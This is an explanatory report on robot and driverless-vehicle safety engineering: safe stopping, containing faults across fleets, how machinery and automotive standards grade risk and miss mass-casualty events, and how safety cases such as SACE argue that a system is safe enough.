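Negri classifies a robot stopping for no reason as lost working time. In a driverless car on a fast road, the same fault could kill people, so a safety channel that can only cut the power can make some machines more dangerous.

The problem is clearest in walking robots, which need power to stay upright. Agility's current Digit uses a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors stay powered after someone presses the emergency button until the robot can stop without falling over. This requires working motors, a charged battery and software that can still balance the robot, but a fault in any of these may be the reason someone pressed the button.

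Agility's next model, Digit 5, is meant to reach a safe position before anyone gets close. It can stop or sit down when it detects a person, and Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company designed it to work without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

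Kneeling is sensible because a low robot is steadier and releases less energy if it topples. If a 70 kg robot lowered its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, a fall would release about 340 joules instead of 600. But if kneeling took two seconds, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 metres before the robot was down, and at a blind corner the robot's sensors may not detect someone that far away.

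Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, a safety company, on safeguards external to the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes a hand-held stop control and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A sensor around a corner could give the robot considerably more time to react, but the robot would need a reliable connection to it. Agility has already seen the effects of an external safety controller losing contact.

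Digit 5 also makes the safety channel more complex, because the channel has to recognise people. Agility plans to do this with AI running on an Nvidia computer inside the robot. The company says it wants to measure how often such models fail and monitor them after deployment, which is sensible because the robot can't respond to a person by kneeling if it fails to detect them. Legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots, according to Claims Journal.

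Other makers are trying different sensors. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes an Italian humanoid with separate safety controls and a skin that detects both touch and nearby objects. The robot is still unproven at work, and its first shipyard tests are due in early 2027.

The Wuhan stoppage showed that the right place for a car to stop may be some distance away. To reach a lay-by or exit after a fault, the car needs enough working sensors, steering and brakes, which requires back-up systems that add weight and cost. Driving on also gives the car more time to make a mistake, and at 30 km/h it travels 500 metres every minute.

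A drone that cuts its power falls, and from 100 metres a 2 kg drone would hit the ground with almost 2,000 joules of energy if air resistance didn't slow it, over three times as much as a toppling humanoid. Extra rotors can keep a drone flying after one motor fails, and a parachute can soften the landing if they all fail. But extra rotors add weight, and a parachute needs height to open and may drift into traffic. Flying over empty land helps with nearly every kind of failure, though it makes deliveries slower and rules out some customers.

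Safe stopping gets harder when many machines do it together. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On a ferry, the boat's motion triggered the device in every one of these cars, and each device worked as designed. The cars couldn't drive off at the port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

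### Keeping a fault from spreading through a fleet

Software updates are the most obvious way for one mistake to reach many robots. Makers can release an update to a few machines first, watch them, and widen the release in stages. Suppose an operator of 3,000 taxis starts with 30 of them, each driving ten hours a day. If the update contains a flaw that causes one crash in every 10,000 hours of driving, the operator has only a 3% chance of seeing a crash on the first day and a 19% chance of seeing one within a week. The same flaw would cause about three crashes a day if every taxi had the update.

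Staged release is very good at catching common faults but much weaker against rare ones. It also misses flaws that need a particular trigger, such as a date months away. It delays urgent repairs too. If an attacker already knows about a security hole, every extra day of testing leaves most of the fleet open to attack.

If an update goes wrong, the operator can restore the previous version. This requires few resources, mainly room to store a second copy of the robot's software. But an update that breaks the connection may also prevent the operator from sending the command to restore it, so the robot should be able to do this by itself if the new version fails its checks. Rollback can also bring back old security holes, so designers have to stop attackers from triggering it.

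Software diversity limits how many robots can share a flaw. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If a fleet of 1,000 robots uses it, the expected number of affected robots is ten. If half the fleet uses a different program with the same 1% chance, the expected number is still ten. The chance that at least one program has a flaw roughly doubles, but each flaw can affect only 500 robots.

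This is worthwhile if people can respond much better to the smaller event, for instance because the unaffected half can keep working. It is less attractive for a small maker with a fixed budget, since splitting testing between two programs could make both worse. Customers can get some of the benefit by buying from several makers, if those makers don't rely on the same components or cloud provider.

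Robots should also be able to reach a safe state without the network. In Negri's design, safety must not depend on the cloud, so each robot carries the computer it needs. The onboard computer adds cost, uses battery power, and can't draw on information that only other robots have. A car without a connection also can't ask a remote worker for help with a confusing junction.

A robot that keeps working after its connection drops may miss an emergency stop command, but if robots stop whenever they lose the connection, one network failure can halt the whole fleet. Negri proposes that robots acknowledge each safety command and that the system resend it up to three times. Resending helps with a brief burst of interference but not with a longer outage. Stopping after a short wait is usually fine for a warehouse robot, but a road vehicle must be able to park itself first.

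A command that stops every robot at once can be useful in an emergency, but it also gives an attacker a single target. Operators can reduce the danger by limiting such commands to one area at a time and by letting each robot find a suitable place to stop. These measures slow the response when the whole fleet does need to stop.

Finally, makers can isolate the safety controls from the network. The safety computer can send reports but accepts nothing from outside except a request to stop, and only a technician on site can change its software. An intruder who takes over the main computer then can't switch off the protection. The drawback, as with the separation Consumer Watchdog wanted for cars, is slow maintenance. A technician who could update eight robots a day would need 2,500 working days for a fleet of 20,000.

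Feng and colleagues recommend combining runtime assurance with hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. For example, an electrical limit on a motor can cap its speed even if an intruder sends a false command. But a fixed limit has to suit every situation the robot will meet. A low speed cap makes sense for a household humanoid, but it could leave a car unable to keep up with motorway traffic.

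## What do safety standards require, and what do they leave out?

Safety standards set out how a maker should decide which protective measures a robot needs and how reliably each one must work. They protect the person next to a machine quite well. They provide much less guidance on failures that could kill many people, and several exclude the robots and cargoes most likely to cause such a failure.

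### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 13849 is the main standard for safety functions in machinery. In an international survey in 2012 and 2013, 90% of 715 people working for makers or users of machines said they used the standard. IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has written a guide to the 2015 edition, which ISO revised in 2023.

The maker first writes down the machine's limits, including its purpose, the space it needs, how long it will last and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Engineers then list the hazards at every stage of its life. They have to include cleaning, setting up and clearing faults, which is sensible because most of the American robot deaths that Layne found involved maintenance. At this stage they assume that the machine has no protection, so that they don't overlook a hazard because a fence already guards against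 it.

Makers then reduce each risk in a fixed order. They start with the design, for example by making an arm lighter or slower. If that isn't enough, they add guards and protective devices, such as a fence with a door switch that stops the arm. Finally, they tell users about the remaining risk through training, instructions and warning signs. According to IFA, makers may rely on information instead of a technical measure only in exceptional cases, when no technical measure is economically reasonable.

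The order makes sense because the later measures are easier to defeat. A light arm stays light whatever people do, but Kenji Urada climbed over the fence around his robot, and a sign protects only people who read and obey it.

### How reliable must a safety function be?

When protection depends on the control system, ISO 13849 sets a required reliability for each safety function, from level a (the lowest) to level e. The level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way.

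| Possible injury | Exposure | Avoidable | Hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Rare and brief | a | b |
| Reversible | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Irreversible or fatal | Rare and brief | c | d |
| Irreversible or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and it counts as long if they spend more than 5% of the machine's operating time there.

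IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in many industries and uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, gives the hourly bands for safety functions that are in frequent or constant use. They line up with the ISO levels as follows:

| ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures per hour | On average, at most one in |
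|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| – | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |

Suppose a worker puts parts into a robot cell every five minutes. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams across the opening, should stop the arm whenever the worker reaches in. The arm could kill the worker, who is often within its reach, and it moves too fast to dodge. The stopping function therefore needs level e, which means fewer than 100 dangerous failures per billion hours.

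The engineers add up the failure rates of all the parts the function depends on. If the light curtain has 20 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller has 10, and each of the arm's six motor drives has 15, the total is 120, and the design reaches only level d. Drives with 10 failures each would bring the total down to 90, which is low enough for level e.

A dangerous failure here means the arm would not stop. It injures someone only if they reach in before anyone notices the fault. So even at the limit of level e, injuries should happen less than once in 10 million hours, which is more than 1,100 years of non-stop operation.

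### What the hourly figure misses

These calculations mainly cover random hardware failures. Software faults are present from the start, so ISO 13849 addresses them by setting requirements for how makers write and test the software. Lundteigen notes that the calculated figures omit some types of failure and depend on uncertain data and assumptions. A robot can therefore have a very low calculated rate of dangerous failures per hour and still share a dangerous software flaw with every other robot of its model.

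ISO 13849 covers common-cause failures only within a single machine. If a safety function has two channels, for example, the maker must show that one event, such as overheating or a short circuit, is unlikely to disable both. IFA describes a checklist of eight typical measures worth 100 points in total, and the design must score at least 65. This helps keep one robot's backup working, but it doesn't stop a bad update from reaching 20,000 robots.

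If 20,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 40 million hours a year. At the hourly rate for level d, a safety function would fail dangerously between 4 and 40 times a year across the fleet. As with the taxis that depend on one server, the average doesn't show whether the failures happen one at a time or all at once.

IFA explains that a maker may reduce the required level by one step if dangerous events are unlikely, for instance because similar machines have had few and mild accidents. But the new machine must be at least as well protected as those machines, because their protection may be why they had so few accidents. This is a good rule for precaution in general. It also means that makers of humanoids can't use the accident record of factory arms to justify a lower level, since those arms have mostly worked behind fences.

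### Which standards apply to which robots?

A maker usually combines general standards such as ISO 13849 with one for its particular type of robot. Coverage is best for the oldest types:

| Robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 |
| Driverless factory truck | ISO 3691-4 | Current edition from 2023 |
| Service robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; replacement in final draft by mid-2026 |
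| Self-balancing industrial robot | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft by mid-2026 |
| Road vehicle | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | 2018, 2022 and 2024 |

The new edition of ISO 10218 is the standard's first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine. It makes explicit the functional safety requirements that the old edition only implied, includes the force limits from ISO/TS 15066, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

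BSI's proposal for a new standard describes a gap in the existing ones for walking robots: ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that have to balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry. Companies were already using walking robots when BSI wrote the proposal.

ISO's draft of ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A planned second part will cover how to fit such robots into a particular workplace. Europe plans to adopt the standard through a project that began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

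A humanoid in a shop or a home falls under the service-robot standard instead. When it published the current edition, ISO (2014) warned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions. The replacement ISO is preparing sets requirements according to the conditions of physical contact with people and adds information on functional safety. ISO is also drafting a standard with requirements common to industrial and service robots, but that work is at an earlier stage. In early 2026, China published a national framework for humanoid standards, which is mainly a plan for the standards it wants.

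For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification has a gap or the sensors are inadequate, as when a car misjudges someone lying in the road. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on a safety case, and UN regulations set further requirements for automated driving.

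ISO 26262 was written for vehicles with drivers. It rates each hazard by severity, by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by controllability, meaning whether people can still avoid the harm. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that only hazards with the worst rating on all three receive the strictest level. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that controllability is a potential problem when nobody is driving. The cautious solution is to assume that no one in the car can help, which would move many hazards to a stricter level.

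### The law in Europe

European Union law gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow these standards, because authorities presume that a machine that meets an officially listed standard also meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. The current law is the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation will replace on 20 January 2027.

The regulation requires makers to protect control systems against tampering. It also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning, so makers can't certify them themselves.

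The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act as passed in 2024 set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest.

### One death or many

A failure that could kill 100 people should normally have to be much rarer than one that could kill one person, but the severity scales in the machinery and car standards treat the two the same.

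ISO 13849 has only two severity classes, and the upper one covers every irreversible injury, from a lost finger to a hundred deaths. IEC 62061, an alternative standard for machinery, has four classes, but Aalto University's *Risk Estimation using IEC 62061* describes the highest as "death, loss of vision or a hand". In ISO 26262, the top class covers life-threatening and fatal injuries, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. The standard's definition of severity refers to harm to "one or more individuals", as Koopman and Widen quote it, but the scale has no higher class for harm to many people.

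This can result in a weaker requirement for a hazard that exposes more people on average. Suppose a factory robot carries a cylinder of chlorine past the main gate, where 300 workers gather for five minutes in each eight-hour shift. The exposure is rare and brief, so the function that prevents a collision needs only level d. The function that protects the worker who loads parts into the robot cell all day needs level e, which is ten times stricter. Yet on average about three people are near the cylinder at any time (300 × 5/480), compared with one at the cell.

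A careful engineer would notice the problem and send the cylinder by another route, as the rule to start with the design encourages. The maker may also choose a higher level than the table gives. But the table doesn't prompt anyone to count the people at the gate.

Safety functions are also usually defined for one person at a time. IFA gives the example of a large machine with 20 emergency-stop buttons and 50 motor drives. Although each button stops every drive, the calculation includes only one button, the control logic and the three drives that endanger a person at the worst location. This is sensible for protecting that person, but the result would be misleading as an estimate of how often any of the 50 drives fails to stop.

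Many small risks can also add up in cars. Koopman and Widen note that carmakers typically examine hazards one by one and consider the car safe if none is unreasonable. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks. If a car had 500 hazards and each killed someone once in a billion hours, each would look negligible, but together they would kill someone about once in two million hours.

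Some losses fall outside the standards' definitions. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people and emphasizes what the vehicle itself does. Koopman and Widen describe the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with its work, and a mass stranding of robotaxis that one company blamed on a concert overloading the phone network. They asked what would happen if an earthquake cut off communications or the power to traffic signals. Part of the answer came in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco during a power cut.

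### Industries that count deaths

The FAA classifies aircraft failures partly by how many people they could kill. Its categories run from "no effect" to "catastrophic". A failure that could kill a small number of passengers is "hazardous", and one that could kill many is usually "catastrophic". FAA guidance limits hazardous failures to about one per 10 million flight hours and catastrophic failures to about one per billion, which is 100 times stricter.

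Level e allows up to one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Aviation's limit is 100 times lower, but the two aren't quite comparable, because aviation's limit applies to the catastrophic condition itself, while a robot's safety function can fail without hurting anybody. More importantly, aviation has a separate class for mass casualties and robotics doesn't.

Stricter requirements for catastrophic failures help only if the maker classifies the failure as catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it relied on the pilots to counteract it. Robot makers could make a similar mistake by assuming that a remote operator will always step in.

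Chemical plants offer a model closer to the machinery standards. Baybutt, in *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)*, uses separate classes for one death and for several. In one of his examples, an operator adds the wrong catalyst to a reactor, which could burst and kill several people. The plant already has an automatic system to quench the reaction, but it still needs a second safeguard, rated SIL 3. If the explosion could kill only one person, his table would require SIL 2, which allows ten times as many failures.

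Guidance from IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, also sets a lower tolerable frequency for accidents that could kill more people.

Robotics could adopt a similar scale, but someone would have to estimate the number of deaths, and such estimates can be rough. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) assumes severity scores for a fatal incident in proportion to the likely number of deaths: 1 for a private car, 2 for a robotaxi and 5 for a highway truck. It gives military vehicles only a 1.

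A stricter class would also be hard to meet. The next step above level e corresponds to SIL 4, which IFA describes as unknown in machinery. Lundteigen writes that some industries exclude it as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions achieve it. For the worst cases, Baybutt's table gives no level, only a statement that one safety function isn't sufficient. The same would often be true of robots. Keeping a robot with a toxic load away from crowds is easier than proving that its brakes will fail less than once in 100 million hours.

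### Loads and places outside the standards

The standards for particular robots also exclude many of the situations in which one machine could kill many people. ISO's draft standard for self-balancing robots doesn't cover the hazards of handling loads such as molten metal, acids or radioactive materials. It also leaves out those of nuclear sites and of places where dust, liquid or gas could explode. ISO's standard for driverless factory trucks similarly excludes the hazards of dangerous loads.

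The 2014 service-robot standard doesn't apply to military robots, flying robots, robots that travel on water or any robot that travels faster than 20 km/h. Honor's humanoid exceeded that speed in the Beijing half-marathon, averaging about 25 km/h, though the limit probably seemed generous in 2014.

Standards have good reasons for their exclusions. Robot specialists may know little about acids or radiation, and a standard that tried to cover every load would take even longer to write. Chemical plants, nuclear sites and aircraft have their own rules, which still apply when a robot does the work. In the EU, a manufacturer must assess and reduce a machine's risks even if the machine falls outside a particular standard.

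The danger lies in combinations that no group of specialists has examined. If a humanoid carried acid through a chemical plant, the plant's rules about acid would apply, but the draft standard for the robot doesn't cover that load. The plant's rules may assume that whoever carries the acid can put it down safely in an emergency. A humanoid that loses power would drop it and might fall on top of it. Until a standard covers the combination, the maker and the plant have to decide together how to handle it, and two plants with the same robot may decide differently.

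These gaps matter most where a single machine can cause a catastrophe. For household robots, the bigger problem is assessing each machine separately.

### Rules for armed robots

Civilian safety standards do little to govern weapons. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons, and the AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes.

For autonomous weapons, the laws of war apply instead. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would be illegal. These rules limit how armed forces may use a weapon, but they don't specify how often it may malfunction.

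Countries also have their own policies. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing and for designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive is closer to precautionary engineering than the laws of war are, because it covers the consequences of a failure as well as its probability. But it sets no public limit on the probability of failure per hour, as the standard for airliners does, and a government can change its own directive much more easily than a treaty.

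International rules specifically for autonomous weapons do not exist yet, but on 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop them within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. All 128 parties to the convention on conventional weapons must approve the result, so any one of them can block it.

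ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that before the conference, seven countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Human control can limit the damage from a malfunction, as it did with Patriot in 2003, but it would have done little at Lohatla, where nobody had time to react. Preventing that kind of accident requires engineering rules, such as requiring solid end-stops, and the countries drafting the new accord could include them.

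## How does a safety case argue that a robot is safe enough?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A maker can write one even when no standard fits its robot. This suits new kinds of robot, because nobody yet knows enough about them to write a complete checklist. The maker chooses the tests and explains why they are sufficient, and an assessor or regulator decides whether the explanation is convincing.

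### The parts of an argument

Suppose a company claims that its robot will not run into walls in an office building. The context of this claim includes the building, the robot's speed and the people who work there. The company's evidence is 1,000 test runs in a similar building, where the robot found the walls with a laser scanner and never hit one. Its argument is that a robot that avoids walls in one building will avoid them in a similar one.

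This argument assumes that the laser can detect every wall. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that some sensors, such as laser scanners, can't detect walls or doors made of translucent material. Glass walls therefore raise a doubt that could defeat the claim, even if the company reported all 1,000 runs honestly. More runs in the same building would not remove the doubt. The company could add a different type of sensor, or change the context by keeping the robot out of buildings with glass walls.

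An assessor using a checklist might have checked only whether the robot had a scanner and had passed its tests. But judging a safety argument takes more skill than ticking boxes, and two assessors may disagree.

In a full safety case, engineers split the main claim into smaller ones and keep splitting until they can support each with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree diagram.

### The eight stages of SACE

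Hawkins and colleagues developed SACE at the University of York for autonomous systems that work in complicated surroundings, such as streets. They published it in 2022 and revised it in July 2026, mainly by changing the last stage. Engineers use it alongside their ordinary safety work.

| Stage | What the engineers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of what the robot does by itself, the conditions it works in and the situations it will meet |
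| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the robot's decisions, and a list of those that could cause harm |
| 3. Safe operating concept | A definition of "sufficiently safe", rules for the robot's behaviour and, if necessary, tighter limits for when something fails |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each part of the robot, with reasons to think they preserve the intent of the original rules |
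| 5. Design | The design, a log of the main decisions, a justification and an independent review |
| 6. Hazardous failures | An analysis of how the design could fail dangerously, and measures against each failure |
| 7. Operation out of context | Evidence that the robot recognises the edge of its operating domain, and a tested plan for keeping risk low outside it |
| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan, a log and the results of tests or mathematical proofs |

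At the end of each stage, the engineers write the part of the safety case that explains why that stage's results are trustworthy. They often have to return to an earlier stage, for example when a design choice creates a new hazard.

The second stage is to compare the robot's real surroundings with its internal picture of them. An office robot can go round an obstacle it has detected, but will probably hit one it hasn't. False detections can also cause accidents. A driverless car that wrongly detects a cyclist on a roundabout may stop unexpectedly, and the car behind may run into it.

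The seventh stage is difficult because the edge of an operating domain is often vague. A farm robot designed for rain but not snow has to recognise when sleet has turned into snow. Engineers can build in a margin, so that a drone able to fly in winds of 15 km/h treats 12 km/h as its limit. Handing control to a person may take too long. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can need about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. At 100 km/h, the car would travel almost a kilometre in that time.

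For parts that learn from data, such as a vision system, SACE refers engineers to a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The engineers first turn what the robot needs from the learned part into measurable requirements, such as the share of pedestrians it must detect at 20 metres. They then justify their choice of data, train the model and test it on data that its developers have not used. Finally, they check that it still works inside the robot, where the camera may be dirty or the computer slow. Because AMLAS requires an argument at every step, an assessor can ask, for instance, whether the training data included people lying in the road.

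SACE covers only one robot at a time and only the work that engineers do before deployment. It relies on their ordinary safety process to look for common-cause failures. It also leaves open how safe is safe enough, which is hard to settle by asking the public. No option won a majority when the UK's Law Commission asked people whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver.

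The American standard UL 4600 fills some of these gaps. It covers a product's whole life, including maintenance and software updates, and requires an independent assessment. It also contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address unless the maker explains why a topic doesn't apply. These lists help engineers notice what they have forgotten, but they can include only problems that somebody has already thought of. Like SACE, UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk.

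### A claim about 2,000 delivery robots

Neither method provides a ready-made argument about a whole fleet, but engineers can build one in the same way. Suppose a company runs 2,000 delivery robots on a city's pavements and wants to show that no single fault can make more than 50 of them unsafe at once.

The company first has to define its terms. A robot is "unsafe" if it moves into someone's path or stops in a road. "At once" means within ten minutes, the time staff need to react. "Faults" include those an attacker causes.

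The safety case also has to justify the figure of 50 unsafe robots. If each unsafe robot endangers two people, and each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of death or grave injury, 50 unsafe robots would cause 0.1 casualties on average. If the whole fleet were unsafe, it would cause four.

The engineers might then split the main claim into four:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Doubt that could defeat it |
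|---|---|---|
| No more than 50 robots run a new software version until it has passed a trial | Release records, and tests in which engineers try to send the version to a 51st robot | The trial may miss a flaw |
| If the driving program fails, a separate safety controller keeps the robot safe | Tests with deliberate faults, and design records showing separate sensors, power and software | The program and the controller may depend on the same thing |
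| A robot that loses its connection finds a safe place to stop | Tests that disconnect many robots at once, including on crossings | Hundreds of robots may head for the same place |
| Nobody can control more than 50 robots with one stolen key | Records of how the company issues keys, and trial attacks by outsiders | An intruder may take over the system that issues the keys |

These sub-claims are enough only if a fault can't reach many robots in some other way. Ice, a wrong map or a failure of satellite positioning could affect the whole fleet, so the company would also have to show that the safety controller can handle them.

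The first sub-claim is the easiest to check, but it protects less than it seems to. After the trial, all 2,000 robots run the same version, with any flaw the trial missed. The main claim therefore depends mostly on the safety controller. Every robot has the same controller, but a flaw in it should be harmless as long as the driving program works.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that one fault can't disable both the program and the controller. Suppose both read the time from the same clock and crash on a date that neither can handle. Every robot stops where it is. If 3% of the 2,000 robots in the fleet are crossing a road, 60 are left standing in traffic and the main claim is false. Engineers can test for this by setting the clock forward, but only if they realize that the clock could cause a failure.

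The company could rely less on their imagination by allowing no more than 40 robots on crossings at a time. Each robot would request permission from a server and wait on the pavement if it got no answer. A fault that stopped every robot would then leave at most 40 in the road, whatever its cause. Deliveries would be slower at busy times, and the limit would not help if a fault drove robots off the kerb. Unless the company had good evidence against that kind of fault, it should make the narrower claim that no single fault can strand more than 50 robots in traffic.

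Doubts about the sub-claims also combine. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of three sub-claims and 70% sure of the one about the safety controller. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all four are true is 60%. Raising their confidence in the controller to 90% would increase this to 77%, whereas raising one of the others to 99% would increase it to 63%. The percentages are only opinions, but they help the company decide where to look for more evidence. In SACE's diagrams, a black square marks each point where engineers must argue separately for their confidence in, for example, the completeness of a list of hazards.

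### A trial in a nuclear glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed container in which people handle dangerous materials, usually through built-in gloves. A British team had one with two robot arms and imagined adding AI that would identify radioactive samples and guide the arms in cutting, cleaning and packing them. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes what the team learned from writing a safety case for this system. They had completed the first two of SACE's eight stages.

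A glovebox should be much easier to analyse than a street. Its operators control the light, pressure and humidity, and the only injuries the team identified were cuts and radiation exposure. Even so, the robot had so many possible tasks that the team limited the safety case to four, including moving an arm and grasping an object. They excluded passing items out of the box, which they knew was hazardous, because they thought current technology couldn't do it autonomously.

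The analysis did produce useful requirements. For example, an arm carrying an object might hit its own mounting frame and break the box's seal, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame.

The work was slow. A small change in one of the first stage's three parts could force the team to redo another. The second stage produced so many possible outcomes that the team had to rank them by severity to find those that could hurt people. The team expected a safety case for AI to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first, though experience should reduce this.

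For rare catastrophes, the most serious problem was telling whether the team had missed anything. SACE requires engineers to validate the results of each stage, but Mulvana and colleagues found no specific guidance on how to do so. They asked other colleagues to review their list of hazardous scenarios and acknowledged that it might be incomplete. Peer review helps, but reviewers with similar training to the team's may overlook the same scenario.

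The team also concluded that engineers can't apply SACE after choosing the hardware, because its early stages should shape the design. But the team's own hardware already existed, and they thought that few nuclear robots are designed from scratch.

They found that simple pre-programmed steps could replace many of the AI's decisions. This may be their most valuable finding, because a safety case doesn't need to argue that a learned controller is safe if the controller has been removed.

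The trial is limited evidence about SACE. The AI was hypothetical, most of the stages were unfinished, and two of the review's six authors had helped write the method. The trial shows that a safety case can reveal hazards and take a lot of work, but not that robots with safety cases have fewer accidents.

### The UN driving regulations

Safety cases are becoming central to the rules for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Makers must submit a safety case showing that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system, meaning company procedures for controlling risk throughout a vehicle's life. After release, they must monitor and report on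 their vehicles' performance. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict tests with pass marks. The authorities don't have to accept a maker's evidence as it stands. They may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley. This flexibility is useful when cars differ so much, but it makes the result depend heavily on the authority's skill and persistence.

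Cars that use a single AI model for the whole driving task will be particularly hard to assess. In October 2026, Japan asked for further work on these cars because it was concerned that investigators might not be able to see why the model made a decision or reproduce its mistakes. A maker could then have plenty of evidence that the car usually drives well, but little explanation of why it would drive well in a new situation.

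One of the two versions of the regulations, UN Regulation 185, sets conditions for approving vehicles, and countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185, and it will fail if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

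The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct force in national law. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that each participating country must consider adopting the regulation but can decline and give its reasons.

It is unclear how far either version covers the failure of a whole fleet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, which suggests that the regulations do not yet require one. The UK has also raised the possibility of new requirements for cars that don't get expected remote support, which was part of Waymo's problem during the San Francisco power cut.

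Existing provisions may help a little. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs discusses a rule against unreasonable disruption of traffic, which a hundred stopped taxis would probably break. But a maker could show that each car behaves sensibly when it loses its connection without considering what happens when all of them lose it at the same time.

These rules might not cover the delivery robots in the example. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups thought such robots might need their own vehicle category.

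### Looking for support instead of flaws

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them look for evidence that a system is safe and don't try hard enough to prove it unsafe. Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005.

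Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. Many involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave warned that engineers who assume from the start that an aircraft is safe may collect evidence for that view instead of analysing the risks.

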